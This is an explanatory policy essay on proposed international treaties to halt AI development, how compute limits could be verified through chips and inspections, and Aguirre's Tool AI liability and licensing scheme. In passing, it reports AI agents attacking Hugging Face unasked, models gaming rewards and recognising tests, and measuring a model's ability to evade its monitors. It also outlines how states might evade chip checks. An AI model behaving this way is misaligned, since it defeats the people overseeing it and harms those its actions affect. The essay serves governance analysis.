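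These rules would restrict speech. The American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. AI research is a harder case, since scientists have published its methods for decades and use them in many other fields. A cheaper way to train a medical model may also work for a general one. The Technical Body could change which research is restricted at any time, so a lawful project could become unlawful halfway through.

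Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, because capabilities would keep growing through better methods if governments limited only compute. This argument is more convincing for a long halt than for a short one. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of nine during a two-year halt without research restrictions, and governments could compensate by lowering the compute limit. Over twenty years, it would fall by a factor of more than three billion.

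### Violations and the use of force

If one member suspects another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The accuser can then ask the Executive Council for help, including a short-notice inspection under Article X. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions.

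This procedure works poorly in the most important case, a serious dispute between the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and a refusal would be suspicious. But the council could do nothing, and each government would have to decide alone how to respond.

Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. It must also state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext to seize territory or change a regime. In return, other members promise not to treat such an attack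 as aggression. Abecassis compares the coalition to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat.

Enforcement could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent. A country outside the coalition has not promised to tolerate an attack. The attacker judges the evidence itself, and the council reviews it only afterwards. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. But that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

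Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that clear rules make the threat of force more credible and harder to abuse. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 without a treaty that provided for it, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat to bomb data centres in China, Russia or the United States is much harder to believe, so the threat of force, the agreement's last resort, is weakest against the countries with the most AI expertise or the strongest armed forces.

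### Why not something cheaper?

Scher and colleagues considered several less drastic plans and rejected them all. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so waiting for clearer signs of danger, though cheaper for now, could mean acting only after such a model exists. Governments would then have to police its use as well as the training of new models. During the wait, chips would spread and states might build secret data centres. Better defences would help, but some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always be much cheaper than defending against them.

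Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and governments can end a long halt early if they no longer need it. They also doubt that AI can do the alignment research. Early systems may be unable to solve the problem, more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and people would have to trust the work of systems that might be misaligned.

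Most of this follows only if alignment is very hard. Scher and colleagues give general reasons to think it is, but say they do not fully defend the claim. Someone who agrees with Amodei that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk has much less reason to accept foreign inspectors in every large data centre and bans on research.

### Running models as well as training them

The agreement also depends on the technology staying much as it was in 2025. Building frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find. If a different approach needed far fewer chips, a project would be much easier to hide. In the conference version, published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still consider their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warn that new capabilities or methods could make it less effective.

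One of those changes may already have happened. The original report assumes that letting people run existing models is fairly safe, because in August 2025 these models did not seem obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By October 2026, METR had attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. If today's models can speed up AI research that much, inspectors need to know what the models are working on, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Interviews with a few thousand researchers would not reveal what a large group of agents had discovered. Scher and colleagues had warned that monitoring would become more invasive, more expensive or even impossible if governments waited.

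### Two earlier drafts

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a shorter treaty two years before MIRI's. It had the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of its text with the MIRI agreement but gives power to a new international agency instead of two governments.

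| | Miotti | Treaty accompanying the book | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules begin at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Use prohibited | Use allowed | Use allowed |
| Research | No general ban, but limits fall as methods improve | Covers any improvement to frontier methods, and approaches beyond machine learning | Covers work that brings superintelligence materially closer or undermines verification |
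| Who decides | An agency still to be negotiated | A council of 15, mostly by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |

Miotti's ban on possessing and using models above the ceiling would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. The ban would be far more disruptive today. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the compute the ceiling allows.

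A member of the council of 15 cannot block an inspection of itself, because a majority can overrule it. But other countries could also outvote the United States and China together on how to govern a technology in which those two lead, which makes both less likely to join.

### A coalition without the whole world

Some countries will refuse to sign at first, and a single one could undo the agreement by building superintelligence. MIRI also warns that a holdout could attract researchers whose work is illegal at home or host secret projects for member countries, and that its companies could undercut competitors that bear the cost of complying. Those competitors would then press their own governments to stay out of the agreement.

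The coalition's main advantage is its control of hardware. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. Members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders might still rent chips in a member's data centre, but inspectors would monitor those chips like any others, and members could stop renting to outsiders.

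Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get technical and financial help. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions and import bans on their AI services. The ban on assisting prohibited research would also apply to members' citizens abroad, so an engineer who moved to a non-member country to continue such work would risk arrest. Former AI developers could get funding for safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit.

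An export ban could work well against a country with few chips and no way to make more. It would work less well against a large state that already has many. With 100,000 H100s, such a state could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, long before the ban had much effect. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join the agreement, and relies on their dependence on trade with the United States and China to persuade them. Sanctions might persuade a country like the United Arab Emirates, but they are less likely to work on one that thinks superintelligence will decide its future.

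The plan fails if China refuses to join. China has many chips, a growing chip industry, skilled researchers and nuclear weapons. Export controls could slow it down, but if the coalition's members halted, China would have as long as it needed to overtake them. If the United States refused, the coalition would lose Nvidia and most of its influence over the other suppliers, and the most advanced developers would carry on. MIRI's argument that partial membership is enough therefore assumes that both countries have joined.

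### A duopoly

Even countries willing to accept a halt might object to who runs it. Under Article IV, a group of Indian hospitals that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would normally need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The American and Chinese governments could also amend the agreement without anyone else's consent.

Many governments already resent being left out. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that in September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed. Scher and colleagues argue that their small council reflects where the power lies and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments must agree. Under their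 proposal, other countries with influence over AI could join the council.

A halt could also give governments more power over their own citizens, since it requires them to register computing equipment and keep track of scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this power, but think a race is much more dangerous. They expect that between one and ten people would be in control if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it. This is a good argument for a halt if the alternative is superintelligence, but it is less persuasive against milder restraints, such as Amodei's, which might avoid both dangers.

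### The cost of delay

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would mean forgoing valuable AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. How much these losses matter depends on how much superintelligence would benefit people and how likely it is to kill them.

About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, delaying it by about 13 years would lead to 800 million deaths. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to the same number of expected deaths. On these rough figures, a halt of several decades would lead to more deaths among people alive today than it prevented, even if it removed the danger completely. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the halt could last more than 130 years before that happened.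 Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

The calculation leaves out what existing models and specialised AI could still achieve during a halt, which reduces what is lost by waiting. It also leaves out the research that only more capable models make possible. Some safety researchers would rather keep building such models under strict supervision, partly because studying them could show how to align the next ones.

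### Getting in

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. They describe one possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information on their most important systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
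3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The United States and China have taken some small steps toward cooperating on AI. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to create a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, though they have not published a definition of an incident. In November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The US Treasury secretary announced this agreement, but no written statement included it.

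These steps are not progress towards a halt. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In November, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. MIRI points out that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017, but agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to halt. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an essay for Foreign Affairs, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, and proposes an international standards body instead.

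Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is absent. MIRI rightly replies that many policies look impossible until an alarming crisis or a surge of public support makes them possible. But the Hugging Face incident was alarming, and the two governments have so far responded with talks and a hotline. A treaty like this one would probably require a much worse shock, which might come too late.

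### Getting out

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. A single, internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

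None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. Lifting the halt would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong it indefinitely, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that followed. Miotti's draft is more definite, since its agency could lift the moratorium once there was compelling evidence that the agency could build and deploy superintelligence safely. But under both designs, researchers could not test their methods on the systems they are forbidden to build. Success with weaker models would be some evidence, but experts could disagree for decades about whether it is enough.

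The halt might also end before anyone had decided that ending it was safe. Factories would keep making chips for running existing models, and a country that left the agreement could switch its chips to training within days. If its rivals did the same, the result would be the overhang that critics of the 2023 pause letter feared, with a sudden leap in capabilities and less time for safety work than if the halt had never happened. The ban on research would limit the leap, because developers would have more chips but few new methods. Article VI also lets the council restrict how many chips factories make.

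Article XV requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during that time. A small country might comply under pressure, but a superpower that had decided to race would almost certainly keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but either side could then use the switch in an unrelated crisis. Destroying the chips and dismantling the factories would be safer still, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this option because people would also lose the AI they already use.

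## Verifying a limit on AI development

An agreement between rivals lasts only if each can check what the others are doing. Nearly all plans for verification start with chips, because nobody can search every laptop for a forbidden program or find out what every researcher is thinking.

### Why chips

Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. AI chips come from a handful of factories, and anyone who wants thousands of them must house, power and cool them, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and can cross borders in seconds. Compute can also be measured, so a rule based on it leaves less room for dispute than one based on a definition of superintelligence.

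It is only a rough guide to danger, though. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a government that only wants to slow development, or to make developers use certain safety techniques, must monitor training much as it would during a complete halt. Barnett works at MIRI, which advocates a halt. Laws based on liability or on companies' own reports can work with far less monitoring.

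### From the factory to the data centre

The first check is a record of every new chip and where the factory sends it. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, because few factories make the most advanced chips.

The next step is a register of data centres. The MIRI draft would give each country 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The country would register the chips' location, type, number and connections, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so that a country couldn't report chips as scrap and keep using them.

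Inspectors would then compare the register with what they found on site. To find undeclared sites, governments would look at satellite images, electricity consumption and purchase records. They would also rely on whistleblowers, who would have legal protection and a confidential way to report. An employee can reveal, for example, that a declared data centre is doing forbidden work labelled as permitted work, which a count of chips would not show. Barnett adds that few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

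Scher and colleagues take encouragement from arms control. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are calculating, so inspectors of AI development would also have to find out what the chips were doing. Military data centres are even harder to inspect, because a government that is complying with the limit may still refuse to let foreign inspectors in, and its rivals cannot tell whether it is hiding a violation.

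Most of this is still a proposal. No international register of AI chips exists, and the compute thresholds in European and Californian law depend on figures that developers calculate themselves.

### Checks built into the chip

Engineers could build some of the checks into the hardware. Aguirre describes several such features, which rely on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chip, would set the rules.

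- Location: a station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away.
- Allowed connections: each chip can connect only to chips on an approved list. Training a large model takes very fast links between many chips, so the list limits the size of a training cluster.
- Metered use: the chip does a licensed amount of calculation and then stops until the governor renews the licence. Renewal could require signatures from several governments, so that no single one could license a forbidden project.
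- Attested training: the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

Similar technology is already common. People can lock a stolen phone remotely, and some manufacturers sell processors with features they unlock later for a fee. Aguirre concludes that today's AI chips contain the hardware for a first version.

MIRI's researchers are less confident. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that remote checks were at an early stage and that owners could probably get around them, for example by refusing to update their chips' software, if inspectors did not know where the chips were. Barnett says the mechanisms must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they can withstand an attack by a state. This is a much harder test than a phone lock faces, because an intelligence service can take a chip apart in its own laboratory. The MIRI draft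 therefore starts with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and would use on-chip checks later to make inspections less frequent.

If governments trusted none of these methods, they could switch off the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips had no power. This would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

### What the thresholds mean in chips

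An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but a training run might effectively use 4 × 10^14. At that rate, one chip would take 2.5 billion seconds, or about 29,000 days, to perform 10^24 operations (FLOP), so a developer with about 290 chips could do it in 100 days. The table applies the same arithmetic to the main thresholds in law and in the proposals.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Chips needed for 100 days |
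|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, new models | 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs approval and inspectors on site | 3 |
| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | 29 |
| MIRI draft, new models | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | 290 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk and adds safety duties | 2,900 |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | The developer reports its compute to a regulator | 2,900 |
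| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer has disclosure duties, most of them only if its revenue exceeds $500 million | 29,000 |
| Aguirre, total compute | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibited | 290,000 |
| Aguirre, speed | 10^20 FLOP per second | Prohibited | Does not apply |

Aguirre's speed limit is roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100s. It applies to running a model and is meant to stop a system from becoming superintelligent through speed alone after training.

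The stricter the cap, the smaller the project that inspectors must be able to find. A cluster of 290,000 H100s would cost about $9 billion at 2025 prices and would be hard to hide, because it would use roughly 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. But 290 H100s would cost about $9 million and fit in one large room, which is why the MIRI draft also limits unmonitored groups to 16 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

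Rules must also define what counts as an operation. Chips perform arithmetic faster at lower precision, so the same hardware can complete very different numbers of operations in the same time. The MIRI draft counts either all operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

### How a fixed limit loses force

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates how fast better training methods weaken a compute cap by comparing models' test scores with the compute used to train them. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, three years of better methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could then build a model that would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP today.

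A government that hid 3,000 chips would need more than two and a half years to train a model with 10^26 operations using present methods. If those methods became six times as efficient each year, a project that started a year from now could build an equally capable model in about 160 days, and one that started two years from now could do it in 27.

The next table shows how long until a developer could build today's 10^26 FLOP model without exceeding each cap. It compares a sixfold yearly gain with the lowest and highest estimates Barnett cites.

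| Cap | Gain of 3 times a year | 6 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

These figures assume that research continues unrestricted. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require governments to restrict some research.

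Figures published on 4 December 2026 make the problem more urgent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, 2026). Many took much less. Outsiders had generally assumed that training took more compute.

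California's threshold therefore does not cover most of Anthropic's new models. A company with one model above the threshold must still publish a safety framework, but it need not issue a report for each model below it. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish warns that a 10^26 threshold can miss strong models and says that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic supported that threshold in California but has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

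The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably still covers most frontier models, but perhaps not for long. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched with less than 10^25 FLOP in about 11 months. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable, so the EU can adapt without rewriting the law.

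Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would have stopped none of the models Kaplan described, although METR's findings suggest that such models already speed up AI research substantially. Aguirre chose the figure in 2025, when it exceeded the compute used for any existing model, and intended governments to adjust it. They would now have to set it far lower to restrain anyone. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is low enough to stop frontier training today, but Kaplan's figures reduce its safety margin. If a frontier model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26, a developer could match it under the cap in 1.9 years instead of 2.6.

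The disclosure immediately worried people who had relied on monitoring compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, called it "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements. One of these, Plan A, would publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller, unmonitored clusters are enough, publishing the methods helps secret projects.

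Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more compute. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. That would require 29,000 chips running for 100 days, which would be hard to hide. But Nesov's numbers are guesses, and another year of sixfold progress would reduce the number of chips needed to fewer than 5,000.

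### Measuring something other than compute

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's Pachocki, who suggested in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. A company would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows, so it reflects progress that a compute cap misses. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who for that reason considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

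Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) sets out the evidence, including figures from OpenAI. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
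|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It could also make AI less safe. Kaplan fears companies would do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores by any means. In Anthropic's tests, larger pretrained models showed less misalignment, although Kaplan warns that models are getting better at recognising tests. Companies' loss figures are also difficult to compare, because each company measures loss on its own data.

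Kaplan would combine several measurements instead:

- the capabilities of a model after all its training
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Embedded evaluators would check the results, and companies would wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

These measurements reflect the danger more directly than compute does, but they are much harder for a rival to verify. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model. To check Kaplan's figures, they would have to test a company's best unreleased models and examine its research. Anthropic might allow METR to do this, but would hardly allow a Chinese official to. A capability test also comes too late to prevent anyone from creating the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR assessment, found that the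 capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Another option is to limit only the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, leaving the rest free for other purposes. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count toward the limit. They expect companies to relabel their work to get around the limit, so they would rather count some harmless research than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting all compute would be simpler, but companies could then no longer put the rest into safety research. Their approach still requires someone to check what each large project is doing.

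### Smuggled chips, scattered training and copied models

*The Closing Window*, published in August, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Some are political, such as companies growing powerful enough to block restrictions or a war between the United States and China. Others would prevent governments from verifying that a limit is being followed.

Smuggling makes a limit on AI development harder to verify because smuggled chips may leave no formal records of payment or shipment for investigators to trace. Most chips are still in a few large data centres, but Barnett stresses that the absolute number of missing chips matters more than their share. If the world had 10 million H100 chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough to train a frontier model if someone gathered them in one place. A government that expects a ban may also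 stockpile chips beforehand.

Distributed training would make it unnecessary to gather the chips in one place. A hundred groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if they could be linked without losing efficiency. The chips would cost about $50 million. The draft prohibits such a network, but inspectors would have to discover it. Slow internet connections make this kind of training less efficient, though frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, lowering the 16-chip limit or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But lowering the limit would bring inspectors to many more small businesses and universities, and a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

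Existing models are the hardest problem for verification. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Barnett estimates that the weights of leading open models (the numbers that training produces) take up around one terabyte. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that could escape monitoring under the MIRI draft, have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold such a model. If running such a model were dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips.

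A developer also could not reassure its rivals by promising to delete the model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

### How long governments have

Barnett rates how easily governments could reverse each development. They could reverse a refusal to accept inspections, because leaders can change their minds. The spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, and advances in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

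The paper gives no deadline. Barnett argues that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, so they should act early. A sceptic could reply that this argument would justify precautions at any time, whatever the evidence. But *The Closing Window* defines "catastrophically dangerous" models to include those that can greatly help to develop a dangerous successor. Given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, some existing models may already be close to meeting that definition.

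The recommended precautions would not themselves stop development:

- Governments would find existing chips, act against smuggling and require new chips to prove their location in order to work.
- They would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- They would pay for research into monitoring methods that can resist attack by a state.
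- Developers would report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware. Governments could also station inspectors inside the companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants.
- The United States and China would exchange the locations of their major data centres and information about the progress of their AI.

Barnett describes the present costs as relatively small, but some people would bear more of them than others. A university that rents its computing power depends on a large cloud company, and could lose access if that company or its government objected to the research. A chip that must report its location to work could fail when its network does. Exchanging the locations of data centres would help each country find targets for an attack. Scher and colleagues see some value in this vulnerability, because a government that keeps its chips in a few known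 places knows that others could disable them if it broke the agreement.

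## Tool AI: building controllable systems instead of AGI

Inspectors have to monitor chips to enforce compute caps because developers would otherwise build larger models. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre keeps caps as a backstop against superintelligence, but relies on liability and licensing to steer companies away from AGI by making Tool AI the better business.

### The three-property test

Aguirre thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with all three could pursue its own plans in many fields, better than the people who might want to stop it. Tool AI lacks at least one of these traits, which makes it easier to control.

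The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turns this idea into a test. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks or complex actions in the world without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. The number of strong properties determines the system's risk tier. The classifications of AlphaFold, GPT-3 and o3 come from the institute, and those in the other two rows are based on its definitions.

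| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | 1 |
| GPT-3, an early language model | Low | High | Low | 1 |
| A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert | High | Low | High | 2 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | Low | High | High | 2 |
| A frontier agent of 2026 | High | High | High | 3 |

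The last row seems right, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a long attack that nobody had asked for, and frontier models match experts at many tasks. It is still open to dispute, since Claude is much weaker at choosing research problems than at writing code. When the institute published the test in February 2025, Tier 3 described systems that companies hoped to build. It probably now includes products on sale, so a law based on it would have to restrict existing systems as well as discourage new ones.

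The border between Tiers 2 and 3 is also easy to cross. A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent by running its answers as commands and sending back the results. Aguirre therefore also counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. By that standard o3 belongs in Tier 3, along with most strong general models released since. He admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can turn into an agent, and suggests training models to have little ability to plan.

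Counting properties can also understate the danger of a narrow system. A passive AI expert in virology would share Tier 1 with AlphaFold, though it might help someone design a pathogen. Aguirre would move it to a higher tier because of what people could do with it. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, and in *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he compares a tool to a chainsaw and an AGI to a pet tiger.

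### Liability and safe harbours

Under ordinary negligence law, someone harmed by an AI system has to prove that the developer was careless. Aguirre wants legislatures to treat building or running a system with all three properties as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that in the United States includes blasting with explosives. Liability would then be strict, so the developer would pay for any harm, however careful it had been. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full sum from any one of the companies responsible, which would then have to pursue the others for their share. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

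A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which the ordinary rules apply again. A developer would qualify by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it used little compute, or that there are strong guarantees of its safety. A credible estimate would be enough to show low compute use, but an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve a safety case for the other claims.

Aguirre starts with liability because it could take effect sooner than regulation. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, so a legislature could make the rules stricter without first creating an agency or writing detailed standards. He also wants judges to be able to order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

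British law offers a partial precedent. A policy brief from interface, a think tank, notes that under the Automated Vehicles Act, liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. The brief recommends the same shift for AI agents, because a user with little control over an agent can do little to prevent harm.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal identity of AI agents, argues that holding an agent's human principal responsible has no deterrent effect if the principal could not practicably have prevented the harm. Strict liability has the same limit, but a developer who cannot make a system safe can still decide not to build it, and Aguirre hopes strict liability will lead developers to make that decision.

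### Licences

Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large disasters. He wants a regulator to prevent them instead, using the tiers as a licensing system. The table gives the Future of Life Institute's version.

| Tier | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | No requirements | A safety audit, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
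| 2 | The developer registers with the national authority | The authority approves an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | The authority approves a safety and security plan | The authority certifies a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that people can always switch it off |

A further tier prohibits any model above Aguirre's compute caps. The institute defines Tool AI as AI that people can control with the degree of assurance its tier requires, so an AGI with the necessary proof would count as Tool AI. Aguirre's version of Tier 3 is slightly more lenient because it requires a guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm instead of a complete proof.

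### One company's choice

Suppose a company wants to sell AI to drug makers. It could build a general research agent that reads the literature, designs molecules and orders experiments, or a tool that only designs molecules for chemists to consider. The agent would bring in more revenue, but it has a 2% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, compared with 0.1% for the tool. Suppose also that victims who must prove carelessness succeed one time in four. The table gives the yearly figures in millions of dollars.

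| | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 900 | 600 |
| Running costs | 300 | 250 |
| Expected harm to other people | 400 | 20 |
| Expected profit if victims must prove carelessness | 500 | 345 |
| Expected profit under Aguirre's rules | 200 | 345 |

If victims must prove carelessness, the company builds the agent, because other people bear most of the expected harm. Under Aguirre's rules, the company would have to pay for all the harm the agent did. A safe harbour would keep the tool under the ordinary rules. The tool then earns more, unless the company can reduce the agent's annual risk below about 1.3%.

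This assumes that the company can pay. If it is worth only $5 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected payment falls to $100 million and the agent again earns $500 million. Joint and several liability helps if a richer company supplied the underlying model, because victims could collect from the supplier. The supplier would then have a reason to refuse the business or charge more for it. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. Neither would work for a disaster too large for any company or insurer to cover.

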